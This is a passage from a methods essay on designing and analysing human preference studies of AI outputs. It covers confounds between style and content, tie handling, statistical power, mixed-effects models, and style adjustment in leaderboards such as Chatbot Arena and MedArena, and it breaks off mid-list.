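Presentation still affected the ratings of faithfulness. Girdhar and colleagues normally cropped and resized the videos so that raters couldn't recognize a generator by its format. When they kept the original formats, Emu Video's average share of wins on faithfulness rose from 86.6% to about 89% according to the paper's table, or 93.1% according to its text. Cropping had removed the sides of some competitors' wider videos, so restoring them should, if anything, have helped the competitors. The researchers suspect that raters learned to recognize Emu Video and favored it.

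Later studies mostly vary the questions and instructions. In *Loupe* (2026), raters compared videos generated with and without an added system, using prompts that require factual knowledge. They preferred the videos made with the system in 89% of pairs for visual correctness, 83% for faithfulness and 68% for aesthetics. The system may have made the videos prettier, but raters could not answer "tie", so those who saw no difference in beauty may have picked the video they already favored. *WorldJen* (2026) also forces a choice, and tells raters to judge "prompt-faithfulness, not visual polish". A similar instruction wasn't enough to separate appropriateness from surface quality in the 2020 gesture challenge.

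All three studies compare different videos, so quality can still influence the vote. A near-miss prompt would remove that influence for video too. The changed detail can be the order of events, such as whether a baker dusts the basket before or after adding the dough. Raters have to watch the action to answer, because a single attractive frame doesn't reveal the order.

### Speech and the preceding dialogue

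A synthetic voice can sound natural and still deliver a line the wrong way. In an example from *ProsodyLM* (2025), Tom says that Isabella pushed a chair, and Jerry asks whether she dragged it. Tom should answer, "No, I said Isabella *pushed* the chair forcefully!" If Jerry had misheard "chair" instead, Tom should say the same words but stress "chair". The researchers had GPT-4o write 10 sentences and four misunderstandings of each, then checked whether the pitch of their system's speech moved to the right word. They didn't ask listeners, so the test measures whether the delivery changes, not whether it sounds right.

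Most listening tests use an average opinion score. *Location, Location* (2021) suggests that this score may not contain enough information to show whether a delivery suits its context, so it has listeners also mark where in a sentence the delivery goes wrong. It uses questions and answers because a question creates a stronger expectation about which word to stress than an audiobook sentence does.

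Researchers can also run one test with context and another without. In *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024), listeners rated naturalness without context in one test. In another, they saw the preceding sentence or exchange and rated how suitable the speech sounded. The test without context provides a baseline for the speech alone, but it can penalize good delivery. For example, a heavily stressed "pushed" may sound odd until the listener knows the question it answers.

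Adding context doesn't guarantee that listeners judge only whether the speech fits it. *PromptTTSD* (2026) has listeners rate from 1 to 5 how well emotion, pace and manner suit the dialogue. Its description of a score of 3 includes "insufficient expressiveness", so a listener might mark down a subdued voice even where the dialogue calls for one.

*CONCSS* (2023) comes closer to a swap. Its system generated speech using either the real dialogue or an unrelated one, and listeners rated the results. But the two recordings differ, and one may simply sound better, as in the gesture test with the wrong conversation partner. Playing a single recording after two different questions would keep the voice, words and audio quality the same. Listeners would hear Tom stress "pushed" once after Jerry mishears the verb and once after he mishears the object, then choose the exchange that sounds right. Adding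 a second recording with the stress on "chair" would balance any general preference for one of the questions. A voice that stresses neither word should score 50%, however natural it sounds.

These studies test how a system delivers a line that somebody else wrote. A spoken chatbot also chooses the words, so the studies don't show whether listeners can separate what it says from how it says it and from the audio quality. *Human or Machine?* collected separate scores for recorded conversations, but relied on instructions to keep the scores independent.

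A crossed experiment could vary a spoken reply's relevance, delivery and sound quality independently. Researchers would write a relevant and an irrelevant reply, have the same voice deliver each in a suitable and an unsuitable manner, and add noise to a copy of every recording, which gives eight versions. Noise is easy to add without changing the words or the delivery, as television engineers found when they degraded sound and picture separately. Delivery is harder to isolate because it can change the meaning. "That's just great" is praise in one tone and a complaint in another, so a transcript alone can't always show whether the reply was relevant.

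## Collecting and analysing the judgments

The rating form, the number of raters and the statistical model all affect the result, and a poor choice of any of these can waste carefully made answers, pictures or recordings.

### Response formats

| Format | What one judgment records | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which of two outputs is better | Raters who see no difference have to guess |
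| Choice with ties | Which is better, or neither | Some raters call a tie much more readily than others |
| Graded preference | Which is better, and roughly by how much | "Clearly better" means different things to different people |
| Absolute rating | How good a single output is | People use the scale differently, and good outputs bunch together at the top |

Comparisons usually detect smaller differences than ratings do. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk cite evidence that comparisons are more sensitive and faster, and Kucherenko and colleagues chose them over average opinion scores for the same reason. Ratings are still necessary for judging whether an output is good enough, because a comparison produces a winner even when both answers are irrelevant.

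Allowing ties changes the result, and so does the way they are counted. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Sixty see a difference, and 48 of them prefer A. The other 40 see no difference. If they call a tie and the researcher counts each tie as half a vote for each answer, A scores (48 + 20) / 100 = 68%. If the researcher drops the ties, A scores 48 / 60 = 80%. If the form has no tie option and 24 of the 40 pick A, A scores (48 + 24) / 100 = 72%.

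Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated 10,000 experiments with and without ties. Splitting ties made the results look more precise but consistently underestimated the differences, because it discarded slight preferences like those of the 24 people above. This underestimation outweighed the gain in precision, so they recommend forced choice. A statistical model can correct for ties by estimating how readily raters declare them, but this requires extra trials in which raters compare two identical items.

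Forced choice has a drawback too, because a result of 50% can mean either that nobody saw a difference or that half the raters strongly preferred one answer and half strongly preferred the other. Only a tie option distinguishes these cases, so a study that offers ties should report wins, ties and losses separately.

Graded preferences need a rule for turning words into numbers. Nagy and colleagues count a clear preference as two votes, which gives more influence to people who use strong words freely. An ordered logistic model avoids this by estimating from the data how large a difference people need before they move from "slightly" to "clearly", and that threshold can vary between raters.

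### Question wording and presentation

In the gesture studies that Nagy and colleagues reviewed, researchers asked raters about "natural", "smooth", "diverse", "human-like" or "realistic" motion as if these terms meant the same thing. Motion can be smooth without being human-like, so two studies of "quality" may have measured different things. To measure appropriateness in text, researchers can ask "Which answer better deals with what this person asked?" rather than "Which answer is better?", which lets raters weigh everything.

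Raters should not be able to guess which answer the researchers expect to win. Nagy and colleagues told raters that both videos had the same motion but different speech, without revealing which speech was the original. In a text study, someone who sees the same advice first in plain text and then with bullet points will probably realize that the study is about formatting. Researchers can prevent this with a Latin square, in which each rater sees one of several lists. Every list contains each request once, but in a different version. *Attention extends beyond single words in beginning readers*, a reading experiment, used this method to show every word in all six conditions, but only once to each participant.

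The order of the two answers also matters, since some people favor whichever they read first. Showing each answer first half the time prevents this bias from giving one kind of answer an advantage.

Attention checks catch people who click without looking. Nagy and colleagues gave each rater about 25 pairs and inserted four checks, each with a message telling the rater which option to choose. In the speech study, a synthetic voice replaced part of the audio to deliver two of the messages. All the messages came a few seconds into the video, to catch people who watched only the beginning. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a check.

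Researchers can safely exclude raters who fail checks that have nothing to do with the result. Excluding people for choosing a polished answer that misses the point would be a mistake, because the study is meant to measure how often that happens. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk flag raters whose choices would be improbable given everyone else's, but they advise researchers to look at each case before excluding anyone. In their example, one of 18 observers scored well above the usual cutoff, but they kept that person's data because the answers differed on only a few items and otherwise followed the common pattern.

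### How many votes

If *n* independent votes split about evenly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 / n) = 0.98 / √n

With 880 votes this is 3.3 percentage points, and with 2,400 it is 2 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes.

A study with a margin of 3.3 points will not reliably detect a preference of 53.3%. It would do so only about half the time, because half of all such studies would by chance get a lower figure. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for a 90% chance of detection:

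n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. Detecting a win rate of 56% requires 2.63 / 0.06² ≈ 731 votes, and 880 votes are enough to detect one of about 55.5%. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, Lee found that 17.6% had win rates within 10 percentage points of 50%. A study that finds no difference between two such models may have been too small to detect one.

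A ranking can become stable while the scores are still imprecise. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech synthesizers for Indian languages, about 200 raters were enough for a stable ranking of five systems. The 95% intervals around the scores were still about 17 points wide on average, so small gaps between neighboring systems meant little.

#### Why interactions need more data

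Andrew Gelman, a statistician, explains the problem in the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Suppose *N* judgments with standard deviation σ are divided equally among the four cells of a two-by-two design. A main effect compares one half of the data with the other, so its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

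The interaction is the difference between two differences, each of which compares two cells of *N*/4 judgments:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the main effect. If it is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Precision grows with the square root of the number of judgments, so detecting the interaction as reliably as the main effect takes 4² = 16 times as many judgments.

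A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. When the estimated interaction is statistically significant, it will be more than three times too large on average, because only exaggerated estimates pass the threshold.

The factor of 16 depends on how large the interaction is. In a follow-up post (2023), Gelman gives examples with an average effect of 20. If the effect is 15 in one group and 25 in the other, the interaction is 10 and the factor is 16. If the effects are 10 and 30, the factor is 4, and if they are 0 and 40, detecting the interaction takes no more data than detecting the main effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, makes a similar calculation for follow-up studies. If the original study had 100 participants, testing whether a new variable reduces its effect by 70% takes 800 participants.

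These figures apply to questions such as whether formatting helps poor answers more than good ones. Swapped designs need less data, even though fit is technically an interaction between response and request. They compare the average of the matched cells with the average of the mismatched ones. This comparison equals half the difference between differences and has the same standard error as a main effect.

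### Few raters or few items

The margin-of-error formula assumes that every vote is independent. If 40 people cast 22 votes each, their 880 votes partly repeat the same 40 sets of tastes. A standard approximation is

effective votes = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 880 votes count as 880 / 3.1 ≈ 284, and the margin of error rises from 3.3 points to 5.8.

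In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how many more ratings are needed to detect a difference between two models when the analysis accounts for the same person rating several items. They used a dataset in which the same people had rated social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20, and simulated two models, one of which had 30% of its responses altered at random. When they treated ratings of different comments as independent, 500 ratings were enough to show a significant difference on seven of eight measures, but they needed 1,000 or 2,500, depending on the measure, when they kept each person's ratings together.

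*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, conservatively counts each participant as one observation. With 34 participants, it had an 80% chance of detecting a preference of about 74%. Participants chose the personalized response 62% of the time, and detecting that preference would take about 135 people by the same method, so the paper treats its result as descriptive.

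A small set of items can mislead in the same way as a small group of people. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would distrust a comparison between two groups of five very different people, yet many compare equally small sets of stimuli. If a text study uses only five requests, an apparent effect of formatting may come from one request that happens to suit a list.

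More raters cannot make up for too few items. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that as the number of participants grows, the chance of detecting an effect approaches a sometimes low ceiling set by the sample of stimuli. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example from 40 people each responding to 40 stimuli. Preference studies may need a different total, but they should also spread their votes over many people and many items.

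### A worked example

In an invented study, researchers write four answers of equal length to each of 40 requests. Two fit the request fully, and two fit it only partly because they replace the most useful advice with something true but less relevant. In each pair, one answer is in plain text and the other has headings and bullet points. Raters compare each answer with a *reference answer*, a separate plain-text answer that also fits only partly, and choose the one that better deals with what the user asked.

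One hundred raters see 24 different requests each, with six answers of each kind. This gives 2,400 votes, 600 for each kind of answer.

| Answer | Wins | Losses | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial fit, plain | 300 | 300 | 50% | 0 |
| Partial fit, formatted | 420 | 180 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Full fit, plain | 480 | 120 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Full fit, formatted | 540 | 60 | 90% | 2.20 |

The odds are wins divided by losses, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For the second row, ln(420/180) = 0.85. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between two scores, so effects on this scale can be added and subtracted.

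A logistic regression describes all four cells with one equation:

log-odds = β₀ + β_C·C + β_S·S + β_CS·C·S

*C* is +½ for full fit and −½ for partial fit, and *S* is +½ for formatted answers and −½ for plain ones. With this coding, each coefficient follows directly from the table:

- *Content:* full fit adds 1.39 to a plain answer and 1.35 to a formatted one, so β_C = 1.37.
- *Style:* formatting adds 0.85 to a partly fitting answer and 0.81 to a fully fitting one, so β_S = 0.83.
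- *Interaction:* β_CS = 0.81 − 0.85 = −0.04.

Many analysts code the levels as 0 and 1 instead. The content coefficient is then 1.39, which is the effect for plain answers alone rather than an average effect.

The variance (squared standard error) of each cell's log-odds is about 1/wins + 1/losses. The four variances add up to 0.0435, so the standard error is √0.0435 = 0.21 for the interaction and half that, 0.10, for each main effect. The 95% intervals are 1.16 to 1.57 for content, 0.62 to 1.03 for style and −0.45 to 0.37 for the interaction. The study would detect a style effect of this size almost every time, but would detect an interaction half that size only about half the time.

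Although both cells have 600 votes, the last has nearly three times the variance of the first because it contains only 60 losses. With no losses, the log-odds would be infinite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that estimates become especially unreliable when more than about 91% of raters agree. Dropping unanimous results makes differences look too small, so they keep those results and add a statistical assumption that very large differences are unlikely. To help avoid the problem, researchers can use a pilot study to choose a reference answer that neither always wins nor always loses.

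#### Percentages and log-odds

Formatting raises the win rate from 50% to 70% for partly fitting answers and from 80% to 90% for fully fitting ones. These increases are almost equal in log-odds. The first is 0.85, and adding 0.85 to the log-odds of an 80% win rate gives 90.3%. In percentage points, the increases are 20 and 10, which looks like an interaction of −10 points and is statistically significant with a standard error of 3.4.

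The earlier example of obvious and subtle mistakes followed the same pattern. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued that researchers can't interpret an interaction in response probabilities until they specify how those probabilities relate to the mental quantity they want to measure.

Analysis of variance, a traditional method for factorial experiments, compares averages and is often applied directly to percentages. Jaeger's *Categorical data analysis* (2008) shows that this can produce spurious results, even after a standard transformation of the percentages. Rating scales have a similar problem, because an answer that already scores 9 out of 10 has little room to improve. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* calls interactions *removable* if they appear or disappear depending on the choice of scale.

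An interaction that reverses the order of two answers, as in the bread example, is not removable. But *Buy three but get only two* argues that in a two-by-two design, the smallest of the three effects (two main effects and the interaction) is always ambiguous. In the invented study, the interaction is the smallest effect whether measured in percentages or log-odds.

Log-odds are the better scale for testing whether formatting is equally appealing in both kinds of answer, and percentages are better for estimating how many people would choose the worse answer. The second question may matter more to a company deciding what to release.

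#### Varying effects for raters and requests

The intervals above treat all 2,400 votes as independent. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain the alternative with an experiment in which seven cats eat 56 meals, 28 of each of two cat food recipes. Some cats eat more of everything, so the model includes a *varying intercept*, which gives each cat its own baseline. Some cats prefer one recipe, so it also includes a *varying slope*, which lets the effect of the recipe differ between cats.

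In the text study, raters and requests both vary in these ways:

log-odds = (β₀ + r₀ + q₀) + (β_C + r_C + q_C)·C + (β_S + r_S + q_S)·S + β_CS·C·S

Each *r* belongs to one rater and each *q* to one request. For example, r_S is large for a rater who especially likes bullet points, and q₀ is low for a request with a strong reference answer. The software estimates the spread of these values. Since the raters and requests have votes in all four cells, the interaction can also vary across raters and requests. Barr and colleagues recommend including every varying effect that the design allows. Their simulations show that a model with only varying intercepts can produce far too many false positives when people differ in how they respond to the manipulation.

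Suppose the effect of style has a standard deviation of 1 across raters and 0.6 across requests. The variance of the average style effect is then roughly

0.011 + 1²/100 + 0.6²/40 = 0.030

The standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.17, so the 2,400 votes provide about as much information about the effect of style as 870 independent ones. With ten requests instead of 40, the standard error couldn't fall below 0.6/√10 = 0.19, however many people voted. A true style effect of 0.4 would then go undetected more than 40% of the time.

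This calculation is approximate. Fitted averages tend to be somewhat larger than raw ones, because combining raters with different tastes pulls win rates toward 50%. We can also use the spread between raters to estimate how many prefer plain answers. If style effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 1, about a fifth of raters do.

A simpler way to allow for differences between raters is to draw a new sample of raters at random, with repeats, recalculate the result from all of their votes, and do this hundreds of times. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk calculate intervals this way. Nagy and colleagues resampled individual votes instead for their realism scores, so those intervals are probably too narrow.

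### Trading style against content

The style coefficient divided by the content coefficient is 0.83 / 1.37 = 0.61, so formatting makes up for about 61% of the difference between a partial and a full fit. The log-odds also predict that a plain answer that fits fully should beat a formatted one that fits partly by 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54, or 63% of votes. If both were plain, it would win 80%. The study did not run this comparison, but researchers can include it to test the prediction.

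Even if all the votes were independent, the 95% interval for the exchange rate would run from about 0.44 to 0.77. As with gloss, the rate holds only for the levels in the study. It is also unstable if the content effect is close to zero, and if the interaction is large, no single rate applies.

The raters were supposed to judge only which answer dealt better with the request, so the style coefficient should have been zero. A value of 0.83 shows that style still affected their judgments considerably. If they had instead chosen the answer they liked better, the exchange rate would describe their taste. A second group could choose the better answer overall. If its style coefficient were about the same, the question about fit would have done little to make raters set style aside.

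Formatting would cause a worse problem if it made fit harder to judge. Suppose plain answers still won 50% of their comparisons without full fit and 80% with it, but formatted answers won 75% and 82%. The effect of full fit, in log-odds, would fall from 1.39 among plain answers to 0.42 among formatted ones. Subtracting a fixed bonus for formatting would not restore the lost effect.

A style coefficient near zero is evidence that the separation worked only if its interval is narrow. Researchers can decide in advance how large an effect they would tolerate, such as 0.2, which would raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. The invented study has a standard error of 0.17, so its interval extends 0.34 in each direction. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, the interval would include effects well above 0.2, so the study was too small to show that the separation had worked.

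### Checklist for a published study

Few papers report everything a reader needs to judge these points. *JUDGEBERT* is unusually open. It reports that five experts rated its outputs and that its sample had a statistical power of 0.33 for comparing its two best automatic measures, or about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. For other studies, a reader can ask:

- What exactly did the raters have to judge, fit or overall preference?
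- Did anyone check that the versions differed only in the intended property?
- Did the researchers balance the order of the answers and keep raters from seeing two versions of the same item?
- Did they exclude raters for reasons unrelated to the result?
- How many different people and items produced the votes, and does the analysis allow both to vary?
- How many ties were there, and how did the researchers count them?
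- If the paper reports an interaction, does it also appear in log-odds?
- If the paper reports no effect of style, how large an effect does the interval still allow?

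## Correcting preference data that already exist

Most preference data come from ordinary use, where nobody controlled the length, formatting or accuracy of the answers. Researchers can't turn Arena's nine million votes into an experiment, but they can use the differences in length that happened to occur. Because the longer answer wins only some of the votes, a regression can estimate how much length affected the results and subtract that effect. This correction, called *style adjustment*, requires no new votes.

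### Style terms in Arena's ranking

As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, Chatbot Arena added four terms to its Bradley-Terry regression, for answer length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages written in Markdown:

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each *z* compares the two answers on one feature, and the regression estimates each coefficient γ together with the models' scores. For length,

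z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale so that their coefficients could be compared. The adjusted score estimates how well a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

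| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one beats it 56% of the time. This is an advantage of about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the 25 points that separated first place from eighth in November 2026. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists adds about 5 points.

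The adjustment changed some models' ranks a lot in 2024. The table shows their overall ranks under each version, and their ranks on a subset of hard prompts.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, unadjusted → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
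| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had shared sixth place with much larger ones, and both fell. LMSYS also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change. Some of these changes look larger in rank than in score, because a small change in score can move a model past a dozen close competitors.

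LMSYS credits earlier work with the same technique, including Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, by Dubois and colleagues. AlpacaEval uses a language model instead of people to choose between answers, and the correction estimates how often the judge would choose a model's answer if length were equal. Its length term is

tanh((length_A − length_B) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Unlike Arena's term, this one depends on the absolute difference, and it treats 500 against 520 tokens exactly like 20 against 40.

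#### The leaderboard in late 2026

Arena's normal text ranking now includes style adjustment, and LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, labels it the default view for the ranking of October 28, 2026. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduced a version that also adjusts for emoji and emotional tone, because newer models had become more expressive.

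The correction may work for one use but not for another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently when models used web search to answer, so in August 2025 Arena returned its search ranking to the plain Bradley-Terry model by default while it studied the difference.

### Votes from clinicians

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar adjustment to votes from clinicians, who asked their own medical questions and compared two models' answers. The study collected 1,571 votes on 12 models and added a fifth style term for whether an answer contained citations.

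| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

The answers that clinicians preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others, but the length coefficient was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues conclude that length adds little once the regression includes the other factors. The data don't support a conclusion that strong, because the coefficient's interval includes 0.249, the value LMSYS found. Length could therefore matter as much to clinicians as it did to the public. The opposite signs for bold text and lists also need caution, because bulleted answers typically have bold words at the start of each item, and a regression has few cases from which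 to separate the effects of two features that usually appear together.

Adjusted and unadjusted ratings correlated at 0.96, which Wu and colleagues present as evidence that style doesn't drive the ranking. But most of that correlation reflects the wide gap between strong and weak models, and the order at the top changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first. There were too few votes to be certain of either order.

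### Which properties accompany a win

Other researchers have looked for the properties that winning answers share, including content as well as style. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, present a method called PROFILE. It measures up to 13 properties of each answer and gives each one a score:

(pairs where the answer with more of it won − pairs where that answer lost) / all pairs, including ties

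In choices between summaries of Reddit posts, serving the same purpose as the original post scored 0.596 and matching its formality scored 0.594. In answers to questions about academic life, dealing with the core question scored highest, at only 0.248. Oh and colleagues also asked models to write responses that would deserve ratings from 1 to 5. GPT-4o almost always made summaries longer when they were meant to deserve a higher rating, so length scored 0.978, although people's choices followed other properties more closely than length.

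PROFILE scores each property separately, so a property can score well because it often occurs with another property that the rater prefers. Suppose a rater cares only about how much content an answer has, and the longer answer has more content in 80 of 100 pairs. Length then scores (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.60, even though the rater is indifferent to it.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) provide a real example of this difficulty in *DecipherPref*. They analyzed 5,000 choices between summaries of Reddit posts, using a Bradley-Terry model that ranks properties of the summaries instead of chatbots. Whenever a summary won, each of its properties counted as beating each of the loser's. Being very short ranked near the bottom, next to covering very little of the original post. The two properties often occurred together, so people may have rejected the short summaries for what they left out.

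#### Flattery and the limits of prediction

The largest of these analyses is Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes from people in the UK and US. Prolific had a language model score each conversation for features such as sycophancy and how far the answer achieved the user's goal. The results are odds ratios, so a value of 1.33 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature multiplies the odds of winning by 1.33, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 57%.

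| Feature | All votes pooled | After allowing for each model's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

About 60% of the apparent reward for sycophancy disappeared once the regression included a strength score for each model. For the pooled figure to have been too high, the models that won more often must also have received higher sycophancy scores, perhaps because the scoring model counted some ordinary warmth as flattery. Prolific instead attributes the excess to weak models that happen to flatter, but those models would lose often and make flattery look *less* attractive in the pooled data.

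The remaining effect is small but credible. Sycophancy had almost no correlation with achieving the user's goal (0.04), and its effect did not change when the regression included the goal score. So better content probably doesn't explain the effect, if the language model's scores measure content accurately.

Prolific also tried to predict which answer each person would choose. Its best methods were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that read both conversations did only about one percentage point better. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points when another model suggested further features based on people's explanations of their choices and Prolific scored those features without revealing the winner. Prolific compares the 66% with a factor analysis in which one general impression accounted for 65% of the variation in participants' ratings. Given the halo effect,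 the match doesn't look like a coincidence to me, but the two percentages measure different things and need not agree.

Guessing would give 50% accuracy but would not explain 50% of the variation, so the similarity between the two figures is weak evidence about why predictions are no more accurate than they are.

The limit matters for style adjustment because a regression can correct only for measured features. Prolific suspects that close votes depend on things its features miss, such as whether an answer suits the user's situation. The missing information therefore probably includes appropriateness, and may also include unmeasured style and inconsistency in people's choices. Asking the same people to repeat the same comparisons would show how much is inconsistency, but Prolific has not yet done this.

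### What a length coefficient contains

Suppose that 100 extra words usually bring content worth 0.3 in log-odds and padding worth 0.1. A regression that includes only the word count assigns the whole 0.4 to length. If model A writes 100 words more than model B and the two are otherwise equal, the choice of correction decides the result:

| Correction | Subtracted from A's lead | Remaining lead | A's expected win rate |
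|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Padding only | 0.1 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Whole length coefficient | 0.4 | 0 | 50% |

The full adjustment makes the models look equal, although A's answers contain more that people value. On Arena's scale, it subtracts 69 points when it should subtract 17. More votes would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.1.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The length coefficient is roughly the effect of the words themselves plus the value of whatever usually comes with them. The bias can also lower the coefficient. If models write more when they can't answer the question, the extra words might come with a loss of content worth 0.1. This loss would cancel the 0.1 for padding, and the length coefficient would be zero even though padding still won votes.

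For example, LMSYS's coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression included length, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them. Adding a good measure of content might also shrink the length coefficient. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Arena gives a similar warning about emotional tone, since cheerful answers may also be better.

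#### Differences within and between models

The length coefficient can miss part of length's effect because each model also has its own score. If one model always writes 100 words more than its rivals, its score absorbs most of the effect of that extra length. The coefficient comes mainly from occasions when a model writes more or less than it usually does. This may be why the length coefficient in MedArena stayed small even though longer answers won more often.

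The regression then applies that coefficient to differences in how long the models' answers usually are, which may have a different effect. For example, one model may write 100 words more than usual because a question gives it more to say, and those words may be worth 0.4. Another model may add 100 words of filler to every answer and gain only 0.1. Subtracting 0.4 from the second model's lead removes the 0.1 it gained from padding and another 0.3 that didn't come from length.

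#### Voters who write their own prompts

On Arena, the people who vote also choose what to ask. A baker, for example, might want a quick tip or a full explanation, so the average benefit of a longer response depends on how many people want each.

A single length coefficient reflects that mix. Subtracting the coefficient everywhere penalizes a long answer twice when the user wanted a quick tip, because that user has already voted against the answer.

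The mix of requests changes over time. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. These chats had longer, harder prompts and involved more coding, so a coefficient estimated from the earlier votes might not fit them.

#### Measuring the missing quality

Adding a measure of content, such as Prolific's goal score, to the regression can reduce the bias, but only as far as the measure is accurate. If it captures half of the content that comes with extra words, the regression will still attribute much of the rest to length. A language model that scores content may also rate polished answers higher, and the regression would then count some style as substance.

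In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines people's votes with a separate measure of the answers' factual accuracy, because voters rarely check claims. Arena counts a claim as factual if credible sources on the internet support it, according to its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). This addresses errors that voters overlook, which no correction for length or formatting can do. But somebody has to choose how much weight accuracy receives, and the measure doesn't show whether a true claim answers the question.

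### Comparison with controlled pairs

LMSYS found that longer answers won more votes, but when Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to lengthen answers to questions from the same site, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. Both results could hold if the extra words in ordinary answers are usually useful and the words GPT-4o added mostly were not. The raters and models also differed between the two studies, so this is only one possible explanation.

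If it is right, padding has a negative value. In the example, content worth 0.5 and padding worth −0.1 would produce the same coefficient of 0.4. The correct adjustment would then *raise* the score of a model that pads its answers, to show how the model would do without the padding, but the regression lowers the score by 0.4.

Jargon shows a similar reversal. People slightly favored it in ordinary pairs but strongly rejected it in edited ones. The two kinds of evidence agree better on structure. People liked added structure in edited pairs, and bold text had a positive coefficient in both Arena and MedArena.

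For sycophancy, the edited pairs showed no clear preference, whereas Prolific's adjusted odds ratio of 1.12 implies that the more flattering answer wins about 53% of the time. These results don't conflict, because a hundred edited pairs are too few to distinguish 53% from 50%. Large observational datasets can detect effects this small, but they are also more vulnerable to small biases, which don't shrink with more votes.

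### When adjustment is enough

Adjustment works well for a property that is unrelated to quality. When Arena added votes from converted chats, it found that these votes favored the answer on the left, so it added a term for position to the regression. If the model on the left is chosen at random, better answers are no more common there, and the coefficient measures only the bias. Arena also added a term for models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier part of the chat. That coefficient may also reflect quality, because such a model might continue the conversation better.

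Researchers can also use adjustment to check a conclusion, by calculating the ranking with none, half and all of the length correction. If one model leads in all three, the uncertainty about how much of the length coefficient reflects padding doesn't affect that result. Each pair of models needs its own check, because the overall correlation between rankings can be high even when individual models change rank a lot. Prolific's adjusted ranking, which removes the advantages of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence, correlated at 0.99 with the ordinary one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth place to tenth.

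A ranking that stays the same after adjustment shows only that the measured features made little difference. An unmeasured feature, such as a persuasive tone, would still affect both the original and adjusted rankings. The adjusted score therefore still mixes appropriateness with correctness, fit with the request and every kind of polish that the regression left out.

#### Calibrating the correction

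If the ranking does change, a small crossed experiment can estimate how much of the length coefficient is padding. Researchers could do this in five steps:

1. Take a sample of real requests, with a long answer to each from one of the ranked models.
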